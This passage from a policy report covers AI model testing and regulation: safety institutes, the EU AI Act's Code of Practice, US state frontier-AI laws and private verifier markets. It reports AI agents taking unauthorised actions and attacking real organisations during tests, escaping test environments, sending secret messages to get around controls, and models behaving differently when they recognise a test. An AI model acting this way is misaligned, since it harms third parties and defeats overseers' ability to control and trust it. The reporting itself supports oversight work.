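The network is still a long way from setting an international standard. Its exercises mainly compare methods, and its published material describes open questions as well as good practice. The participants named in the agent exercise include neither the United States nor China, where the leading developers are based. An agreement among participants such as Kenya, France and Singapore on how to score an agent would not oblige OpenAI or Moonshot to submit one. The United States still takes some part in the network's work, since NIST publicised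 the network's list of key practices. Members met again in Seoul in July 2026.

### Goodwill, politics and models that recognise a test

Developers give the institutes access voluntarily, so one with something to hide can refuse, provide a model too late for thorough testing, or withhold information that would help the testers. The institutes have still obtained substantial access, including to unreleased models without safeguards. In return, developers get free expertise and access to government specialists, and they may speak more openly to a tester that cannot punish them. This arrangement is adequate for learning about cooperative companies, but a minimum standard exists mainly for those that don't cooperate.

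Open-weight models are a partial exception. An institute can download and test one without anyone's permission, as CAISI has done with models from DeepSeek, but only once the public can download it too.

AISI has also made one of the developers' mistakes. In August it disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). It responded by restricting internet access and adding real-time monitoring, SecurityBrief UK reports. A public tester is evidently no safer than a private one if it relies on the same assumptions about containment, although AISI did disclose the incident and has no commercial reason to hide one.

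Political interference has done more damage in America. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started, partly because he had worked for Anthropic, according to Transformer. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Burns's successor resigned after a few months. In November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that officials had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes.

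The centre's name also changed, from CAISI to CAISSI, after Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* explains. Its work has continued. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* features an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, and the Kimi K3 assessment followed in July. Publishing findings about Chinese models while withholding those about American ones would make the centre a poor referee between rivals, however good its tests are.

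Some people think closer ties to the White House might bring the centre more money and attention. The NSA also knows things about hacking that a civilian laboratory does not. These are reasons for the agencies to work together, but not to show the public less of the results. AISI also works closely with intelligence officials and still publishes results.

The third problem, a technical one, is that a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. As thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI admits in its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. AISI calls this problem the main limitation of its September comparison.

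The problem is less serious for tests of ability. A model that breaks into Zero Energy has shown that it can, whatever it believes about its surroundings. A model could deliberately fail such a test but couldn't pass by pretending, and AISI treats the results as a minimum. In tests of behaviour, a model could act either better or worse than it would in reality. Astra may have carried out some of its attacks because it thought nothing was real, which is how Claude Mythos 5 justified publishing harmful software on the actual internet in the spring.

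Better simulations can help. In an April 2026 AISI study, four models did not reliably distinguish its tests from real use, according to a summary by Nexairi. Those models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now several generations old, so the result provides only limited reassurance about Astra. AISI also acknowledges that tests based on past incidents do not reveal new kinds of failure.

### OpenAI's proposal for a federal tester

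In July 2026 OpenAI asked the federal government to take charge of testing the most advanced models. Lehane (2026), its head of global affairs, wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that this should strengthen CAISI and that Congress should consider what role to give it "at the center of testing". He argued that states should leave such reviews to federal experts, who have classified information and technical resources that no state can match. Under the proposal, developers would also have to accept independent audits, report incidents, meet security standards and protect whistleblowers.

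Lehane wanted testing to prevent harm, whereas liability mostly assigns blame afterwards. He also complained that the government was testing models before it had finished its rules. OpenAI had just been through this with GPT-5.6, which it first had to limit to vetted partners at the government's request. A predictable procedure would spare it another such negotiation, and one federal test would be cheaper than several state ones. OpenAI's self-interest does not make the proposal bad. All its American rivals would face the same examiner, and OpenAI asked for a stronger CAISI, even though a small, underfunded one would suit a company that wanted an easy pass.

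The proposal leaves the hardest decisions to Congress. Lehane does not say what result would count as failing, or whether CAISI could then delay the release. Unless Congress settles both questions, developers could take the test, publish a favourable summary and release their models as before.

Congress was considering a more modest proposal, the AI Security and Innovation Act. It would write CAISI into law, making it harder for a president to dismantle, and raise its budget to $20 million, less than a quarter of what IFP thinks it needs.

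## The European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union has already answered some of the questions that Lehane left to Congress. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers to test their most capable models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can inspect those models, fine their developers and keep a model off the European market. The rules apply to any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever it is based. CSIS finds that they cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

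Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, justifies the Act with the same concern that underlies the race models. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, she said competition is now so tough that companies may release products they have not tested enough.

### How a model comes under the strictest duties

The Act sets two levels of duties for general-purpose models. The lower level starts at about 10²³ training operations, roughly what it takes to train a model with a billion parameters, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Developers at this level must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

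The upper level is for models with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, has systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer may contest the presumption by arguing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the day the model met the threshold, so contesting the presumption does not delay them.

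The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A panel of 60 independent experts can prompt it to do so. This partly answers Newsom's objection that small models may be as dangerous as large ones, but a model that can do little besides biology would still fall outside these rules, which cover only general-purpose models. Open-weight models get no exemption at the upper level.

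Article 55 of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, gives the developer of such a model four duties:

- test the model by up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack.

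### One model's path to release

Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. The Commission appointed independent experts to draft a Code of Practice that sets out steps for complying, and published it in July 2025. The Code is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers may rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act until a European technical standard is ready.

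Suppose an American company is training a model called Heron with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and wants to sell it in Europe. (Heron and its test results are invented.) Under the safety chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the company first writes a safety framework, much like Anthropic's scaling policy, that sets out levels of risk and what the company will do at each. While Heron is still in training, the company runs quick tests at points chosen in advance, for example each time the computing power used doubles.

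The full assessment before release starts with identifying risks. Every signatory must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks that its model might create. For each risk, the company describes how the harm could happen. In one scenario, a criminal with little technical skill uses Heron to shut down a hospital's computers.

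The company then tests how realistic the scenario is. The Code expects independent outside evaluators to take part unless Heron is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already gone through the process, or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. With its safeguards off, Heron breaks into a simulated hospital network in four attempts out of ten. The company's framework requires extra protection for a model this capable, so the company adds classifiers and restricts the hacking functions to customers it has checked. In new tests, attackers get past these safeguards 2% of the time.

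The company had set its limit at 5%. After allowing a margin for what the tests may have missed, it judges the risk of cyberattacks acceptable. It may go ahead only if it also judges the other risks acceptable. If Heron failed on biological weapons, the company would have to add safeguards and assess it again, restrict the release, or keep the model off the market.

Finally, the company sends the AI Office a report with its results and reasons. It does not have to wait for approval, as it would under a licensing system. After the release, it keeps monitoring Heron and has to report serious incidents on a fixed timetable. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report is due within five days.

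### Who signed, and what refusal means

The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. No Chinese developer is on the list.

Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainties and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025).

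Meta is still bound by Article 55 even though it refused to sign the Code. A company that hasn't signed must show the Commission that it meets the same duties by other adequate means, and xAI must do so for transparency and copyright. If Kaplan is right that parts of the Code exceed the Act, Meta can lawfully leave those parts out, but it must then prove that its own method is good enough, and risks failing to. Signatories also had an easier first year, because until August 2026 the AI Office treated those that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

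### Powers, and the size of a fine

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections, restrict a model's sale and impose fines. Before then it had to rely much more on goodwill and waited months for access to Anthropic's Mythos, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. Inspectors may ask for any access that the developer's employees have, including access to the source code and trained parameters. They can make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the inspectors are doing. The Commission may also appoint outside experts, after checking at least the past 12 months for contracts between them and the developer. Neither AISI nor CAISI can demand any of this.

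In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It must have initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, that is:

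0.03 × $50 billion = $1.5 billion

This is about 11 days of sales, or a twelfth of what Meta agreed to pay to settle the American lawsuits over its social networks. Exclusion from the market could cost the company much more. If it made a fifth of its sales in Europe, losing them all for a year would cost it $10 billion.

### No fine by December 2026

The Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's breaches when its powers took effect, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in Europe, adds that developers of systemic-risk models got further questions about Article 55. Virkkunen said that about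 ten companies received questions about safety and about 20 received questions about copyright, and that the recipients included Chinese firms.

OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the breaches. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews report, states that the office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission asked, among other things, whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

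By early December, no fine or finding of infringement against a developer of general-purpose models had become public. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

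The Commission's strongest powers are therefore untested, and American opposition and a shortage of staff and money may limit their use. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so a large fine could start a trade dispute. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

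### The developer still sets its own limit

The company that wanted to sell Heron chose the 5% limit itself. A rival with the same test results would have had to hold its model back if it had chosen a limit of 1%. The Code requires both companies to define measurable levels and justify them, but it does not give a number, so a developer in a close race has a reason to set a lenient limit. Karnofsky described a similar pressure on Anthropic's staff when they had to judge whether a model had crossed a threshold.

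Virkkunen does not give a number either. According to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she argued that a company should not put a system on the market if it says the system is very dangerous. That is sensible, but it puts the burden on companies that look hard for danger and report it frankly.

The European rules are still stricter than California's, because California mainly requires a company to follow the framework it wrote, while the Commission can reject the framework as inadequate. The Code also says signatories will often have to use at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method conclusively rules out the risk. If one developer finds a better way to stop its models from helping with weapons, the AI Office can ask the others why they don't use it. This could give the race to the top some legal force, although the Commission would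 have to defend its view of the state of the art in court.

There is also a good reason not to write numbers into the Code. A limit on capability set in July 2025 would now be as outdated as AISI's hardest hacking test. A limit on how often attackers get past the safeguards would probably last longer, because it wouldn't have to change each time models improve.

### Models that never leave the laboratory

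The attack on Hugging Face came from a test, and the Act may not cover tests. Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points to a second exclusion, in Article 2(8). Stijn Huijts, a competition lawyer, concludes that internal research models and tests before release are generally outside the Act.

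The Commission reads the law more broadly. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On this reading, the Act works much like liability, because nobody enforces a rule on how to seal the test environment beforehand, but the developer may have to pay if the model escapes. Bloomberg's sources describe a different theory, that the breaches show a failure to assess risks during internal research. This theory would let the Commission fault the developer's preparation as well as the escape, but it is harder to reconcile with the exclusions.

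The answer could differ between models in the same case. Anthropic's break-ins involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and a research model that it used only internally. If a model was already on the European market when it attacked someone, Anthropic could hardly argue that the attack preceded the model's release. The Commission would find it hardest to apply the Act to the internal model.

Companies may also use an unreleased model internally. The Commission's guidelines count this as placing the model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that runs part of a chatbot behind the scenes would probably qualify, but one that only helps researchers design its successor probably would not. Zuckerberg considers self-improving AI a route to the dominant system he fears. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before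 using a new model in research on its successor therefore applies to a use that European law may not cover. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Two kinds of delay

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule, but the schedule was slow. Developers had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules until a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance. When the Code came out, its chairs named OpenAI's o3 among the most advanced models in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Few customers are likely to be using o3 by the 2027 deadline.

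The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or works inside a medical device, fell behind schedule because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed most of these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). From December 2026, the same package also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Legislators can evidently act fairly quickly when they agree on the harm and need no technical standard to define it.

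The Omnibus left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models intact. The rules for these models did not have to wait for a technical standard because the Code, which took nine months to write, served in its place. Europe therefore has rules in force for the developers of general models while it is still preparing many of the rules for companies that adapt them. This order may be helpful, because in the model by Laufer and colleagues, a weak rule that binds only the adapting company can lower safety, whereas a minimum requirement for the developer does not.

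### Did developers outside Europe change?

American developers changed some of their procedures. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act, according to an article linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, even though lawyers doubt that the Act covers tests. Signing the Code also commits a company to reporting on each of its most capable models, and it can hardly describe a model's dangers differently in Europe than in its other markets.

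It is harder to show that the models themselves became safer. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft of the Code with what leading companies had already published, and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the safety measures. The Code therefore turned much existing practice into an obligation. That is useful when a company wants to drop a practice, but it does not prove that the law created the practice. Anthropic loosened its scaling policy in February 2026, seven months after the Code came out. xAI signed the safety chapter and still got an F in the Future of Life Institute's index a year later.

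The pauses of 2026 are weak evidence too. OpenAI halted some training in the month enforcement began, but it gave other reasons for doing so. There is no clear public case of a developer delaying or altering a model worldwide because of the Act. One may emerge if the Commission opens its proceedings, since no developer has yet had to defend a release in such proceedings.

The Act's influence on legislators is easier to see. CSIS finds that European and American rules increasingly share core requirements for safety frameworks, risk assessment, risk reduction and publication. But the Code's drafters and American legislators both borrowed from the companies' own policies, so the similarity doesn't prove that one government copied the other.

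### The burden on smaller firms

Article 55 mostly doesn't apply to small companies, because few can afford to train a model with 10²⁵ operations. The lower level of duties applies to many more of them. A start-up from outside the EU with a billion-parameter model may have to write the documentation, adopt a copyright policy, summarise its training data and appoint a representative in Europe. The Commission's FAQ doesn't estimate what this work costs. Much of the cost is fixed, though, so it is a heavier burden for a company with ten employees than for Google, as Sacks says of such rules in general.

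Small firms also face a proportionally larger maximum fine, because the €15 million alternative exceeds 3% of turnover for any company with turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €50 million, the maximum is 30% of turnover, although the Commission may fine it far less.

The Act reduces the burden in two ways. Developers that release a free and open-source model without systemic risk don't have to provide the technical documentation or appoint a European representative. A company that adapts someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, and those duties cover only its own changes. For Heron, the limit would be about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than a small firm would use to adapt it for hospitals.

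So would someone who removed Heron's safeguards, if its developer released the model's parameters. Removing safeguards usually takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the original model. The developer would have had to consider this danger before the release, but it could not recall the altered copies afterwards.

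## American state laws: disclosure, audits and licensed private verifiers

The European Commission can send its own inspectors to AI developers, while American states rely more on what developers publish, and the newer state laws leave much of the checking to private auditors. In 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them. New York adopted most of that law, Illinois added compulsory outside audits, and in September 2026 California created a scheme for approving auditors.

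### Four laws side by side

The table follows the texts of the laws in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and the New York State Senate's final bill for the RAISE Act (2026). The New York penalties come from a summary by BillTrack50 (2026).

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | SB 813 (California) |
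|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Same | Same | Auditors that want state approval |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days | Same, but report within 72 hours | Same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit | Meet the state's criteria and report yearly; developers have no duties |
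| Who checks | State officials, from the developers' reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | An auditor that the developer hires; state officials | The Government Operations Agency |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Loss of approval |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2027; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |

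### Publishing one's own rules

Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, the safeguards for models that reach them, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and explain how much outsiders took part in them. A developer may loosen its framework, as Anthropic did with its scaling policy, but must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

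Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's law in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, which she signed in March 2026, closely resembles California's law, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the required frameworks and reports identical. The main differences are New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents and its new office, which can write further rules. The rule-making power may turn out to matter more, since the office could add requirements without new legislation.

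The state laws seem to go further than Europe's on models that are never released. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

However, the duty to report incidents might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. A "critical safety incident" normally involves death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did not physically hurt anyone, and lawyers could dispute whether their secret messages were deception of that kind.

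The penalties are also small for companies of this size. On Parekh's figure of $70 billion a year, OpenAI takes in $1 million every seven and a half minutes. The maximum European penalty on the same revenue would be $2.1 billion. A state could prove several violations, and a court ruling that a developer had broken its own safety rules would embarrass it. But a developer that fears losing the race has little reason to worry about the fine itself.

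### Illinois: an outsider checks

Governor J. B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the technology vendor Carahsoft. The law requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer may forbid copying or require the auditor to read the documents on the developer's premises.

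The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it departed from the requirements and how well its internal controls work. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The state is also entitled only to the redacted copy, so a developer that redacts heavily could hide a good deal from officials.

SB 53 requires no such audit, so California's Attorney General may depend on a whistleblower or the developer's own reports to learn that the developer has broken its rules. The Illinois audit should make violations easier to find, but the auditor checks only whether the company follows its own framework. In August 2025, for example, an auditor could have judged whether xAI's limit on lying applied to its coding model, but would have had no grounds to object that the limit allowed a model to lie half the time.

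### Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a larger role for private checkers in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which develops an idea they first published in 2019. They argue that legislatures and agencies lack the specialised knowledge to write good technical rules for AI, while self-regulation does not make companies answer to the public. In a regulatory market, the government sets the safety outcome, and licensed private verifiers compete to hold companies to it. For frontier models, it could work like this:

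1. The government sets an outcome, for instance that attackers must fail to get help with a biological weapon in at least 999 attempts out of 1,000.
2. Private firms apply for a licence by showing that their methods can achieve that outcome.
3. Every frontier developer must hire a licensed verifier, but may choose which one.
4. The verifier sets the detailed requirements, tests the developer's models and refuses approval if they fail.
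5. The government checks the verifiers' work and withdraws the licence of any that let dangerous models through.

The biological limit is an illustration. One verifier might pay biologists to attack the model for a month, while another builds a program that does the same job in a day. Developers would prefer the second if it were equally reliable, so verifiers have a reason to invest in better tests. Under the proposal, this competition takes place within a mandated standard, which developers can't escape by switching verifiers because every verifier has to achieve the same outcome.

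Hadfield and Clark's proposal is a good answer to Howell, who feared that early rules would lock in a mistake. The government would set only the required outcome, and several methods of reaching it could compete. A verifier could also replace an outdated test much faster than a legislature could.

The proposal works best when officials can measure the outcome, as they can with self-driving car crashes. They can't count AI catastrophes that have not happened, so they would have to express the target as a test result, as in the biological example. A verifier could then meet the target without making the model much safer in real use.

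### The parts that SB 813 enacted

California's SB 813 originally resembled this proposal. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, as the source of the bill. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show how much it lost on the way:

- In an early version, the Attorney General would have designated private organisations for three years at a time. They would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from models that no longer met their requirements. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim showed otherwise.
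- By January 2026 the legislature had removed the certificates and the presumption. A new state commission on AI safety would have approved the verifiers instead.
- The final version has no commission. A late amendment also narrowed the definition of an audit. An earlier draft had defined it as a check on whether an AI system met minimum safety or other requirements necessary to comply with state law. The enacted definition covers the internal controls and processes that a company needs to comply.

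Governor Newsom signed the law on 9 September 2026. By January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for approving "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending or removing them. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff, control conflicts of interest and are independent of the companies they assess. A verifier may charge those companies market-rate fees, but the payment terms may not depend on its findings. It must also report each year on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding.

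With SB 813, California has enacted one part of a regulatory market, the approval of verifiers. The law sets no safety outcome for verifiers to enforce, and it doesn't guarantee them customers, because no developer has to hire one. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it the first such law in the nation but also describes it as voluntary.

The presumption of reasonable care would have given developers a strong reason to take part. It would also have been dangerous, because a certificate from a lenient verifier could have protected a careless developer against lawsuits by people it had harmed. Under the enacted law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm but does not decide the case. This is a sensible compromise, though it may leave the new verifiers with few customers in California.

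A developer that needs an audit in Illinois from 2028 might choose a verifier with California's approval to show that the audit is serious. But Illinois does not require that approval, so a verifier that lost it could continue to work there.

### Verifiers who win clients by being lenient

The main danger of a regulatory market is that verifiers will compete by being easy to satisfy. A developer in a race wants quick approval and can switch verifiers if one finds too many faults. The race to the bottom among developers would then be repeated among verifiers.

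Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis to credit-rating agencies, the private companies that judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but from around the 1970s the agencies increasingly charged the companies that issued the bonds. Government rules also used ratings to limit what banks and some funds could hold, so issuers could hardly do without them. A bank that was turning mortgages into securities could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and then hire the one whose opinion was most favourable. A few large banks supplied much of this business, so a strict agency stood to lose more of it.

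The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American investigation, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its highest rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities from 2000 to 2007. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that had received this rating in 2006. Leniency does not explain the whole failure, because the rating agencies also made honest mistakes about house prices, but they had little commercial reason to look for those mistakes.

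AI verifiers could face even stronger pressure. If five developers each hire a different verifier, each verifier has only one client and loses all its income when that client leaves. An investor can see when a borrower misses a payment, but a poor check of whether a model can help make biological weapons may go unnoticed until someone uses the model to make one.

Illinois and California both prohibit verifiers' fees that depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to approve a developer, but the developer can still hire a different verifier the next year. A verifier's reputation offers some protection, since approval from a firm known for leniency is worth little to customers, but the rating agencies were too lenient even though they also had valuable reputations.

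### Which payments keep verifiers careful?

*Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, simulates a regulatory market to study this problem. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy behaviour that has worked well for others. AI companies can develop their systems safely or cut corners to get ahead. Verifiers can invest in thorough checks or save the money. Companies can also learn to take care only when the verifier is thorough.

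Bova and colleagues compared two ways for the government to reward verifiers. A "bounty" pays a verifier only when it catches a company behaving unsafely. A "vigilant" payment goes to each verifier unless the government finds that the verifier missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected.

The bounty often fails. If companies behave well whenever their verifier is thorough, a thorough verifier catches nobody and earns nothing. Verifiers then stop investing in good checks, and companies start cutting corners again. Bova and colleagues recommend the vigilant payment because it still pays a verifier whose thorough checks have led its clients to behave well.

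An example shows why, using invented amounts that do not come from the simulation. Suppose a thorough check costs the verifier $2 million, a superficial one costs nothing, and the government's payment is $5 million. Companies cut corners only if the check is superficial. Under the bounty, a thorough verifier loses $2 million and a superficial one breaks even, so verifiers have a financial reason to be superficial.

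Under the vigilant payment, the thorough verifier earns $3 million. The superficial one gets $5 million unless the government discovers what it missed. If the probability of discovery is q, thoroughness pays when:

5 − 2 > 5(1 − q), or q > 0.4

If the chance of discovery is 60%, the superficial verifier can expect only $2 million and would earn more by being thorough. If the chance is 30%, it can expect $3.5 million, so even the better payment scheme fails to make thorough work more profitable.

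The government therefore still needs people who can catch a verifier's mistakes, perhaps by retesting a random sample of models. An institute like Britain's AISI could do this, but not a state with no technical staff. The simulation also greatly simplifies real verifiers, who care about their careers and reputations as well as next year's payment.

A field experiment with pollution auditors, described by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), suggests that changing the incentives can work outside a simulation. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had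 others recheck some readings. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. A private verifier chosen and paid by an AI developer would have much the same conflict of interest, though the risk of a frontier model is harder to measure than smoke from a chimney.

Illinois and California both still let developers choose their own auditors. California's power to remove a verifier's approval could work a little like the vigilant payment, because a verifier that repeatedly missed serious faults would risk its future income. The Government Operations Agency still has to write the procedure, and the law does not give it a testing laboratory.

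### The case for one federal rulebook

Congress could replace all these arrangements through pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. Supporters usually argue that companies cannot cope with different rules in each state. In March 2026 Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, warned of "50 different state regulatory regimes", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The framework the White House published that month would have barred states from regulating AI development but let them keep their general laws against fraud and their general protections for children and consumers.

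The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The CCIA also estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the association assumes would follow, so the estimate is weak evidence.

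Keith (2026) reports a better example in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, from a debate in Washington on 1 December. Matt Schruers, the CCIA's president, said that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do it. He added that inconsistent rules are hardest on small businesses, some of which may leave states where compliance is too difficult.

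This complaint is reasonable about AI law in general but much weaker against the three frontier laws. California, New York and Illinois define frontier models and catastrophic risk in nearly the same words, and their heavier duties don't apply to small companies. All three laws also let the state accept equivalent federal rules, at least for incident reports. A company that can meet New York's 72-hour reporting deadline can also meet California's 15-day one.

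The states accept the patchwork argument within their own borders. California's SB 53 overrides new local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois allows only the state government to regulate frontier models. A better reason for federal action is that an epidemic or a cyberattack would spread across state borders, and people in the other 47 states cannot vote in California, New York or Illinois.

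Pre-emption could also weaken liability. The White House framework would stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their products. That would protect developers from some unfair lawsuits, but it could remove part of the pressure that Zuckerberg relies on to keep them careful.

### The case for letting states experiment

Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah who took part in the same debate, called the states "laboratories of democracy" that can give Congress examples to build on. He wants Utah to require published safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protections. He opposed a proposed three-year freeze on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, so he was defending state power mainly over matters such as fraud, deepfakes and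 children's safety.

The frontier laws offer some support for his argument. Illinois adopted the design that California and New York had used and added audits, within months of New York's final version. But the three laws share most of their text, which makes them a poor experiment, and nobody yet knows whether the audits work. Illinois's first audits are due in 2028, so a three-year freeze that began in 2027 could end the experiment before it produced a result.

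Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a milder one based on notices to the people affected. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original law, but that no court had ruled. The state may have been correcting a mistake or giving in to pressure.

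### Pre-emption in December 2026

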